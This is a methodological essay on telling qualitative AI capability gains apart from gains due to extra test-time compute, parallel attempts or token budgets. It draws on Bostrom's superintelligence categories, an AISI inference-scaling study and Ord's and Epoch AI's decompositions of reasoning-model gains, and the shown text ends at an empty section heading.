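# Telling qualitative capability gains apart from speed and parallelism in AI evaluations

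## What counts as more of the same reasoning and what counts as a new kind

Suppose two language models take the same test, and the older one scores 20% and the newer one 60%. The newer model may have reasoned the same way as the older one, only for longer. It may have made many attempts at each problem and submitted the best. Or it may have reached its solutions by steps the older model would never have taken, however long it ran. Any of these could produce the newer model's score, so an evaluator needs evidence besides the scores to tell them apart.

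Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the strongest models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Test-time compute (also called inference compute) is the computation a model uses while working on a task, as opposed to the computation its developer used to train it. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens and sometimes in dollars.

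Serial scaling uses more test-time compute on one continuous line of work, in which each step builds on the last. For example, the model thinks for longer, or criticises its answer and then revises it. Parallel scaling uses the compute on several simultaneous attempts, then selects one by a method such as majority vote, test runs of candidate programs or a model acting as judge. *Parallel-Probe* (2026), a paper on making parallel reasoning more efficient, counts total tokens separately from sequential tokens, meaning the length of the longest single chain. Four 10,000-token attempts run side by side use 40,000 total tokens and 10,000 sequential ones. A single 40,000-token chain counts as 40,000 on both measures and takes about four times as long.

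Changing the token budget alone can change a model's score. Many evaluations allow one attempt under a modest token limit, so a model that fails may just have run out of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compare such evaluations to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

Extra compute seems to close more of the gap between models on some tasks than on others. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five cheap models larger budgets and compared them with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, which answered each problem once. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the best of the cheap models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 77% with a single answer and 87% when it could write three answers and choose among them, on up to four times the budget. Opus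 scored 95%, so the extra compute closed more than half of the gap. On 160 tasks that a model carries out through apps, the same method raised DeepSeek's score only from 49% to 51%, while Opus scored 93%.

The experiment does not show that the mathematics gap is a matter of quantity and the app gap a difference in kind. Four times the budget is a small multiple. Actions in an app also have effects that a later attempt cannot undo, so the cheap model could only draft several plans and carry out one of them, which is a much weaker form of parallel scaling than writing several complete answers.

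### Speed, numbers and quality

Writers on superintelligence distinguished faster thinking from qualitatively different thinking long before anyone could test the difference on a machine. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called a mind like ours that only thinks faster "weak superhumanity." He argued that a prisoner whose captors thought a million times more slowly would eventually find a way out. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though Vinge admitted he could not say precisely what it would be like. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up until it had lived a thousand years, would reach even one human insight. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a recent online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar comparison with chimpanzees. It concedes that intelligence is not a single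 quantity, but finds a clear qualitative gap between chimpanzees and people and warns that a similar gap could open between people and AI.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom has three categories where Vinge had two. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) repeats Bostrom's illustration that a mind running at ten thousand times human speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed would do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", in Bostrom's definition as quoted in *Building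 Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018).

Serial and parallel scaling are small, measurable versions of speed and collective superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group commentary on Bostrom's chapter, explains how the two differ. A group gains most on work that can be split into pieces, but it has to spend effort on communication between them. A single fast mind that tried varied approaches one after another could probably do whatever the group does. For an evaluator, both are therefore more of the same reasoning. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) doesn't have to separate them because it sets its threshold above both. It reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for systems that outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks.

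Clock speed is mostly irrelevant to the comparison. A chip that runs the same chain of thought ten times faster produces the same tokens. It helps only on tests with a time limit, where the model can generate more tokens before time runs out.

### The objection from universal computation

The theory of computation seems to rule out a difference in kind between human and AI reasoning. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules, and according to the Church–Turing thesis it can carry out any mechanical computation. In *Genius dogs*, a mailing-list post, Bostrom (1997) pointed out that anyone of normal intelligence could act as a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program, given enough scrap paper, time and patience. If an AI's reasoning is computation, a person could work through it by hand, and the two would differ only in speed.

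The computer scientist Scott Aaronson used this idea to argue against the dog comparison in a blog post, *The Singularity Is Far*. He argued that computational power has a ceiling because all machines above a certain threshold can simulate one another, though at different speeds, and that people are above that threshold. A mind ten thousand times faster than ours would be impressive, but we could still follow what it did by replaying it in extreme slow motion.

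Bostrom's post contains a case that weakens the argument that a person can match any AI, though he offered it as a curiosity. He proposed training twenty poodles to perform the elementary operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as input and the push of a paw as output. An enormous computer would then run copies of their brains, which would execute the program of a human genius, with the majority's answer used at each step. Together the poodles would perform feats of genius, but none of them would understand what they had done. If that argument works, it also shows that a pack of poodles can match Leonardo da Vinci. The insight is in the program, which the poodles did not write and could not have chosen. A person who executes someone else's program with pencil and paper is in much the same position and may not know why the answer is right.

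A language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token it writes. A person doing these by hand, one every ten seconds without sleep, would need about 63,000 years to produce the first token. In *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, another mailing-list post, Bostrom (1998) granted that people could in principle simulate a superintelligence step by step, but thought that in practice "qualitatively superior" might still be the least misleading description of it.

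In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson also makes the general case for taking such computational demands seriously. Complexity theory studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Aaronson writes that its quantitative gaps are usually so vast that one has to consider them qualitative as well, like the gap between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. If a problem of size *n* takes *n*² steps, doubling the size quadruples the work. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, adding one unit to the size doubles the work, and at *n* = 1,000 no computer will ever finish.

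Aaronson uses the same idea to answer creationists who compare evolution to a tornado assembling a Boeing 747 in a junkyard. A tornado would succeed eventually, but the expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts. Evolution can build on partial successes, and in simulations it often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially, for example as *n*².

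### Gains relative to a feasible budget

Aaronson's distinction concerns what happens as problems grow without limit, and an evaluation contains a fixed set of problems. The evaluator can put a budget in its place. Take a problem that a new model solves at the first try, and two older models, one of which solves it once in 50 attempts and the other once in a billion. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

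$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

To have a 95% chance of success, the one-in-50 model needs 149 attempts and the one-in-a-billion model needs about three billion. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about five cents per mathematics answer. At that price, the attempts on this one problem would cost about $7.50 for the one-in-50 model and $150 million for the other.

An ordinary difference in skill can produce a gap this large. Suppose a solution takes 30 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 88% of the time will succeed about once in 46 attempts, while one that gets each step right half the time will succeed about once in a billion. The table gives the average number of attempts for shorter and longer problems.

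| Steps in the solution | 88% right per step | 50% right per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 46 | 1.1 billion |
| 60 | 2,100 | 1.2 billion billion |

If the weaker model learns after each step whether that step was right, it can keep the correct steps and retry only the wrong ones. It then needs two tries per step on average, or 60 for the 30-step problem. So an evaluator who finds that a billion fresh attempts would fail has not yet shown that the model can't solve the problem another way.

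Real models hit this kind of limit. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that once repeated sampling has solved the easy problems, each further problem often takes exponentially more compute, and performance levels off under any practical budget.

A *quantitative gain* is an improvement that the comparison reasoner (the older model, in this example) could match with a feasible increase in time, tokens or copies. A *qualitative gain* is one that it could not match with any feasible increase. The newer model's gain is therefore quantitative when the older model is the one-in-50 model, and qualitative when it is the one-in-a-billion model, unless that model has a way of checking its steps.

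The distinction depends on what counts as "feasible", which the evaluator has to define with a number. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts needs about $15,000 of compute for the same 95% chance, which a company could spend on an important problem but a student could not. The classification can also change as compute prices fall. If compute became a thousand times cheaper, the $150 million problem would cost $150,000, and some laboratories would pay that. A feasible approach may still be uneconomical. DeepSeek's improved mathematics score cost about 18 cents a problem, against 10 cents for a single answer from Opus, so a buyer might prefer the stronger model even where the weaker one could catch up.

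The comparison reasoner must also be able to recognise the right answer among its attempts. Yang and colleagues tried two ways of choosing from the same pools of candidate programs. When the models judged their own candidates, 376 of 500 submissions were correct. Running each program on the examples in the problem statement and submitting the one that passed the most raised the number to 453. A model that is poor at judging its own attempts can therefore look further behind than it is.

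The reasoner also has to stay the same. If an older model were allowed to spend its budget on training a better model, it could eventually match almost anything, and the definition would exclude almost nothing. *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's point that his three kinds of superintelligence have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually bring about the others.

Part of the original objection still holds. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter considers an agent that speeds up while its surroundings do not. The agent has more time to think before each decision and usually decides better, which one might call an increase in intelligence. Hutter concludes that a clear boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. When the compute needed to close a gap is near the limit of the budget, calling the gain quantitative or qualitative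 is a judgment call, and an evaluator does better to report the multiple of compute required. If that multiple is a billion, there is little doubt that the gain is qualitative.

### The earlier model and the human expert

The two natural reasoners to compare a model with are an earlier model and a human expert. Comparing it with an earlier model shows how AI is changing, but the comparison with an expert is more directly relevant to oversight, since people can in principle check work that they could have done themselves, though more slowly.

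A gain can be qualitative relative to a model's predecessor but quantitative relative to a human expert. Suppose a new model repairs a software fault in ten minutes. Its predecessor would not have managed it in a billion attempts, but an experienced engineer could do it in a week. The reverse can happen in chess. If a new version of a strong chess program searches twice as many positions per second, the old version will play about as well given twice the time, but a grandmaster almost certainly would not, even with a hundred times as long to think.

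The human baseline also needs a fixed budget of time and people. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, includes both in his definitions in *Clarifying and Predicting AGI*. He calls a system a *t*-AGI (artificial general intelligence) if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A one-hour AGI would beat them at taking exams and writing short articles, and a one-month AGI at supervising large projects or writing a new operating system. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. By superintelligence, Ngo typically means a system that would beat eight billion people working together for a year, which comes close to a qualitative gain over humanity as a whole. He doesn't limit the machine's compute, because he expects that a system able to do a task will nearly always need only a negligible share of the world's compute to do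 it. This may be good enough for forecasting, but an evaluator who wants to know why a score went up has to fix the machine's compute budget too.

What the human can learn during the task matters as much as the hours allowed. In the exchange that prompted Bostrom's 1998 post, another contributor imagined a Roman-era philosopher who tests present-day people and finds their answers far beyond his abilities. Bostrom replied that a gifted Roman child who grew up today would be able to do what we do. The philosopher lacks knowledge and concepts that can be taught. An expert who cannot follow an AI's proof because it uses an unfamiliar technique may be in the same position, and a few months of study might be enough for them to understand it. The evaluator should include those months in the human's time budget before calling the gain qualitative.

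## Measuring success across a range of compute budgets

To find out how much extra compute an older model would need to match a newer one, an evaluator has to know how each model's success changes with its budget. A score at a single budget can't show this, because it counts a run that reaches the token limit the same as one that finishes with a wrong answer, even though nobody knows what the model would have answered in the unfinished run. Statisticians call an unfinished run *censored*, as they do a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends.

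In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, for example, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. In one run, the model gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. In another, it made an arithmetic slip, rejected 97 and ended with 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third, it was still testing small primes when it reached the limit. An ordinary score would count the first run as a success and the other two as failures.

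Among ten models tested on competition mathematics, the weaker ones mostly failed by giving wrong answers, while several stronger ones more often ran out of tokens. (The strongest, Gemma4-31B, wrote short answers and seldom reached the limit.) A tight token limit can therefore hide a difference between models. Suppose an older model answers 60% of problems correctly and 40% wrongly, while a newer one answers 60% correctly and 5% wrongly and leaves 35% unfinished. Both score 60%, but with a larger budget the newer model could score anywhere from 60% to 95%, while the older one would stay at 60% unless it also got a second try.

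Evaluators disagree about what to do with unfinished runs. Counting them as failures gives a lower bound on capability. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) instead excludes runs that score zero and use up the step limit from its capability estimates. In the example above, that would give the newer model 60 out of 65, or 92%, which is probably too high because the problems it finished were probably easier. Jiang and colleagues keep the unfinished runs and use the fact that finishing them would have taken more tokens than the limit. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) uses the same kind of information to estimate an upper bound on the time or tokens an agent needs to succeed.

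A larger token budget will not fix every unfinished run. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 5 million tokens each to process millions of product listings, search results or documents. This was too few to read every item, so each model had to build a tool that used fewer tokens, such as a small classifier. The budget cut off 21 of the 60 runs, and the researchers repeated those 21 without the cut-off. Some results improved greatly. For example, Claude Opus 5's average score at detecting AI-written text rose from 0.71 to 0.93, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. But 48 of the original runs had fallen short of what the same model achieved by reading items one at a time, and 47 still did after the reruns. Some failures were unrelated to the budget. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite saw the first 49 lines of a file, mistook them for the whole task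 and stopped with 99% of its tokens left.

The kind of failure also depends on the limits. In *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026), raising the step limit from two to six for an agent searching a memory store increased its success rate by less than two percentage points. Wrong answers fell from 38% of runs to 10%, but runs that went over the evaluation budget rose from none to 38%. Chance also affects whether a run finishes. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 19% of runs used up their budget before producing a score, and the same agent with the same settings often finished on one run and not on the next.

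### Drawing the curve

An evaluator can avoid much of this confusion by measuring success at many budgets, and doesn't need a separate set of runs for each. It is enough to set a generous limit and record how many tokens each run had used when it first reached a correct answer. Suppose a model makes five runs with a limit of 10 million tokens. Three of them succeed, after 0.4, 3 and 8 million tokens, and two never do. The model's success rate is then 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. In general, if run *i* ends with score $s_i$ and first reaches that score after $\kappa_i$ tokens, the average score of *N* runs at budget *t* is

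$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t)$ is 1 if the run reached its score within the budget and 0 if it did not.

Cutting long runs short to estimate results on smaller budgets assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a smaller limit. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that a person plans a day's work differently from a week's, and recommends telling both people and models their budget. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* instead applies several budgets to the same finished runs, because a different prompt for each budget would change what the agent does. This method shows whether continuing helped, but to learn the best a model can do on a small budget, the evaluator has to tell it the budget and run it again.

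Researchers usually plot these curves with tokens on a logarithmic scale, so that each step to the right multiplies the budget. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) explains that a straight line on such a chart means each further percentage point requires exponentially more compute, even though the line looks like steady progress. The article also warns against comparing curves whose compute ranges don't overlap. OpenAI's o3 scored up to 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, against at most 32% for its predecessor o1. But the largest o3 runs used over a thousand times as much compute as the smallest o1 runs, and nobody had published results for both models at the same budget.

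Where two models' curves overlap, their shapes help classify the gain. If the newer model's curve is the older one's shifted left by a factor of ten, the older model can match it with ten times the tokens, and the gain is quantitative wherever using that many tokens is feasible. If the older model's curve levels off at 40% success and the newer one's at 80%, using more tokens in the same way will not close the gap.

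It is easy to mistake a cut-off for a plateau. A curve that is still rising when testing stops gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues check for this by comparing the score *y* at the token cap with the score at half the cap:

$$g_{\text{cap}}=\frac{y(\text{cap})-y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}2}.$$

The result is the recent gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a value below 1 counts as a plateau. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve counts as still rising if the last doubling of the budget added about 0.3 points. Two successes during that doubling are enough in a set of 500 runs. In a set of 60, a single success adds 1.7 points, so on a small benchmark one lucky run can make a plateau count as a rising curve.

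### The AI Security Institute study

McFadyen and colleagues, mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), published the most systematic set of these curves in June 2026. They tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. For two cybersecurity benchmarks, they reused earlier AISI data on a partly different set of models, ten on one benchmark and five on the other. The newest of these models was Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

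All six models in the main experiment used the same simple software, which let them use tools on three of the five main benchmarks. Each model made ten runs at every task in those benchmarks, five with feedback and five without. With feedback, the model was told whether each answer was correct or how many points it had earned; without feedback, it was told only that the answer had been saved. In both conditions, it could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a second model ended the run if three or more answers in a row were essentially the same.

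The token limits in the table count all input and output tokens. The last column shows the average gain from raising the budget from the usual limit to the study's.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
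| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| Cyber CTFs | Short hacking challenges | 71 | – | 50 million | – |
| The Last Ones | Simulated network attack | 1 | – | 100 million | – |

The gains behind the two large averages varied widely between models, by about ±11 points on FrontierMath and ±10 on Humanity's Last Exam. Tokens also matter on the software benchmarks, where the gains were small because the usual budgets were already large and the researchers measured from the top of the usual range. According to AISI's summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench's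 usual budget is tiny, yet multiplying it by more than 600 produced almost no gain.

On TerminalBench and the short hacking challenges, every model's curve was still rising at the cap. On HealthBench, every curve had levelled off within the usual budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, both the oldest and the newest model levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have got stuck, while the newest, Mythos Preview, probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the attack.

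How the runs ended helps explain the plateaus. Without feedback, 92–100% of runs on every main benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and few ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, 34% ran out. So most of the flat curves come from models that had stopped finding new ideas. A larger token limit would not have changed that, but a different prompt or a fresh start might have.

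*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found a broadly similar pattern in public benchmark results. Returns to extra tokens diminished for models from every half-year period, but newer models scored higher at a given budget and generally peaked at a larger one. This is weaker evidence because each point on the paper's curves averages the ten best models at that budget, and those ten may differ between points.

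Letting models submit more than one answer helped on all five main benchmarks. From the first submission to the best cumulative result, success rose by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro, a few extra submissions raised success far more than an extra 14 million tokens did. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. Models kept improving on that benchmark for 12 or 13 submissions, while on FrontierMath and HealthBench 90% of the benefit came within three.

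In these figures, a model gets credit if any of its answers was right, even when it had no way to identify which one. Counting only the first or last answer in the no-feedback runs lowered scores on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro scores didn't change, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

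### Reach, efficiency and reliability

The study also breaks the improvement between generations into three parts. *Reach* is the share of tasks a model can solve at all. The researchers count a task as within reach if the model solves it in at least two runs. *Efficiency* is the number of tokens the model writes to solve a task within its reach, and *reliability* is the share of runs in which it solves such a task.

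For each part, the researchers fitted a regression on the model's release date, the task's difficulty and the interaction between the two. They scaled release dates from 0 for the oldest model on a benchmark to 1 for the newest, so the release-date coefficient is the estimated change from oldest to newest on a task of average difficulty. The table shows the efficiency coefficients converted from a logarithmic scale to percentages.

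| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | no clear change |
| Cyber CTFs | +48.8 | +21.8 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | +14.6 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | no clear change |
| HealthBench Hard | +9.7 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five, and efficiency on four. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking challenges, the gains in reach were significantly larger on harder tasks. This is partly inevitable, since a task that the older models already solved cannot show a gain. The efficiency comparison could be unfair to newer models, because the harder tasks they solve may need more tokens. The researchers therefore repeated it on the tasks that every model had reached and got similar results,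 except on FrontierMath, which had only four such tasks.

The FrontierMath figures look the most dramatic but are the least reliable. With 12 tasks, an increase of 63 points means solving seven or eight more problems. The problems are also public, so newer models' training data may have included some of them, and the scores would not distinguish a remembered solution from greater capability. Averages across tasks also hide declines on individual tasks. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

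### What "reach" proves

METR cites the study's result on reach as a reason to think that new models can achieve scores that were almost impossible for earlier ones at any expenditure. That would be a qualitative gain, and the measure of reach is too coarse to establish it. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each of *n* independent runs, its chance of at least two successes is

$$1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

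The study's main text gives the threshold as two of five attempts, but its appendix pools the runs from both feedback conditions, which makes the threshold two of ten on the main benchmarks and two of five on the hacking challenges. The table shows how often a model would pass each test.

| Success rate per run | At least two of five | At least two of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 2% | 9% |
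| 20% | 26% | 62% |
| 50% | 81% | 99% |
| 70% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Suppose an older model solves each of 100 tasks 5% of the time and a newer one solves each 70% of the time. If a task counts as within reach when a model solves it in at least two of five runs, the older model would appear to reach about two tasks and the newer one about 97. But the older model can solve every task, so the two differ only in reliability, and this measure would count almost all of that difference as a difference in reach. If a computer can check the answers, 59 attempts give the older model a 95% chance of solving any given task, and that many attempts is usually feasible.

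Such a difference can arise without any new way of reasoning. On a 30-step problem like the one in the previous section, raising a model's accuracy per step from 90.5% to 98.8% lifts its success rate from 5% to 70%.

The threshold also distorts measured reliability. A task that passes the two-of-five test has a recorded success rate of at least 40%. The few tasks the older model reached by luck would show an average rate of about 41%, against 72% for the newer model. Reliability would appear to rise by 31 points, when the real gain is 65.

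A model that fails every run in an evaluation may still be able to do the task. With a 26% chance of success per run, it will fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a success rate of even 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 consecutive failures, so testing whether a task was beyond an older model's abilities requires many more than ten runs.

The study's curves and its reach figures do support a narrower conclusion. At the budgets tested, newer models succeed regularly on tasks where older ones rarely or never did, and for several of the older models a longer run would not have helped. The study leaves open whether many fresh runs would have. (The researchers did compare one long run with several shorter ones on the same total budget, but with ten runs per task at most.)

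### Choosing the budget and the rules

Evaluators should test every model over the same range of budgets, from a small one up to the point where the number of tasks solved stops rising. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" this way. How large these budgets must be depends on the tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise by national AI institutes, found that substantially increasing one model's budget made almost no difference on the hacking benchmark Cybench, but the larger of the two limits it tested was only 5 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only with between 10 and 50 million tokens.

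AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for cybersecurity and software engineering tasks grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, the task The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

High token caps cost less per run than one might expect. With a cap of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs averaged about $10 each and none reached $60, though the total cost grows with every repetition. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success. That cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again once most of the remaining runs have little chance of succeeding. Someone paying for results can reasonably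 stop at the lowest point. An evaluator who wants to know whether an older model could ever do the task should go beyond it, because a rare late success would show that the model can.

A large token budget is of little use if the model can't keep track of its own work. Models can read only a limited amount of text at once. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, the smallest limit was 200,000 tokens, and their software replaced earlier parts of a run with a summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. Without a method like this, a run would end or lose its beginning long before it had used 10 million tokens, and the resulting plateau would not be evidence about the model's reasoning.

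The number of submissions allowed and the feedback given should match the use being evaluated. Telling a model whether its answer is right makes sense for programming or formal proof, where a test program or proof checker would provide that feedback anyway, but less sense for medical advice. Stopping repetitive runs saves money, but the judge that detects repetition may mistake a small, crucial correction for a repeat. Evaluators also need to publish these choices. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published accounts of how others had run these benchmarks and found that 42 reported no token limit and 28 didn't report how many answers a model could submit.

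The number of runs can vary by task. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a program that ends the runs once the estimate of a model's performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, the program cut the planned runs by 57–97% without affecting the scores. It collects more data before stopping when the estimated success rate is below 1%, where a single success may be the most important result of the evaluation.

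## Dividing a gain between longer thinking and better thinking

A newer model often writes more tokens than the older one and is also more accurate at the same token count. To estimate how much each change contributed, an evaluator can plot the newer model's accuracy against the number of tokens it writes, with tokens on a logarithmic scale, and fit a line through the points. The line gives an estimate of the newer model's accuracy at the older model's token count. The difference between that estimate and the older model's accuracy is the *training gain*, and the rest of the improvement is the *longer-thinking gain*.

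Suppose an older model scores 40% with 1,000 tokens per problem, and a newer one scores 80% with 20,000. If the newer model's line passes through 50% at 1,000 tokens, 10 of the 40 extra points are training gain and 30 are longer-thinking gain. In general, if the older model uses $t_0$ tokens, the newer one uses $t_1$, and $a(t)$ is accuracy with *t* tokens, then

$$a_{\text{new}}(t_1)-a_{\text{old}}(t_0)=\underbrace{[a_{\text{new}}(t_0)-a_{\text{old}}(t_0)]}_{\text{training gain}}+\underbrace{[a_{\text{new}}(t_1)-a_{\text{new}}(t_0)]}_{\text{longer-thinking gain}}.$$

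The philosopher Toby Ord made this calculation in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a body of text. Since late 2024 they have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Ord asked whether reinforcement learning had improved models' answers at a given length of reasoning or had mainly let them reason for longer. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he took to be the base model from before that training.

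| Benchmark | Type of question | Training gain (points) | Longer-thinking gain (points) | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | School competition mathematics | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science, multiple choice | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Harder competition mathematics | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Claude 3.7 gained 28 points on MATH while writing up to 30 times as many tokens, which is about 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Ord concluded that most of the benefit of reasoning training came from the extra tokens, which cost money every time the model is used.

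The training gain is the less certain of the two numbers. Even with extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so Ord had to extrapolate the line below the token counts in his data. If the extrapolation were off by up to 5 points on MATH in either direction, the training gain could be anywhere from 1 to 11 points, but longer thinking would still account for at least 68% of the total gain.

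A straight line also can't be right near 0% or 100%, where accuracy has to level off. This matters most on the mock AIME, where the older model scored close to zero. Ord tried S-shaped curves instead and found that the training gain was still much smaller than the longer-thinking gain. But percentage points can understate progress at the bottom of the scale. If Claude 3.5 had scored 5% on the mock AIME, training would have raised the score to 9%, and longer thinking would then have raised it to 54%. The first step multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.9, and the second multiplies them by 12. On a logarithmic scale of odds, training would account for 20% of the total gain instead of 8%.

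### Why Epoch AI arrived at about half

Two months earlier, the research group Epoch AI had compared the same two models and attributed the gain about equally to training and longer thinking. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) measures progress as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more pretraining compute the older model would have needed to match the reasoning model. To estimate it, Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating the pretraining compute of a family of models to their scores. The gain for OpenAI's o1 compared with GPT-4o was about 9 on GPQA Diamond. For the two Claude models it was between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

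Ho and Berg divided the Claude gain by comparing Claude 3.5 with Claude 3.7 twice, once with extended thinking off and once with it on. Training and extended thinking each accounted for roughly half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain would be about threefold from training multiplied by another threefold from extended thinking.

Much of the disagreement between Ord and Ho and Berg comes from how they classify the gain from extra tokens. Ho and Berg credited training with everything Claude 3.7 gained while extended thinking was off, although they noted some uncertainty because it was already writing two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5. Ord counted the effect of those tokens as longer thinking. On his MATH line, doubling the tokens adds about 6 points and tripling them adds about 9. If Claude 3.7 without extended thinking falls on that line, it is 12 to 15 points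 ahead of Claude 3.5. Crediting that whole lead to training, as Ho and Berg did, raises training's share of the gain from 18% to between 35% and 44%. The different units in the two analyses may explain the rest of the disagreement.

Ord draws the line between better thinking and longer thinking in the better place, because a model with its thinking mode off can still think at length in its visible answer. But Ho and Berg's wider survey gives reason not to generalise from three benchmarks. On about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined, reasoning models did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts, so there was no gain to divide. The gains were largest in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check answers during training.

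Both analyses assume that Claude 3.7 is Claude 3.5 with reasoning training added. Ho and Berg thought this plausible because Anthropic had described Claude 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded Claude 3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provided better evidence in December 2026 when he published the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. The Chinese AI news site 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a loss of 0.279. A shared pretrained model would explain the match, though two separately trained models could also reach the same loss. If Anthropic did improve the pretrained model, some of Ord's small training gain came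 from pretraining, and reinforcement learning contributed even less.

### Learning to use more tokens

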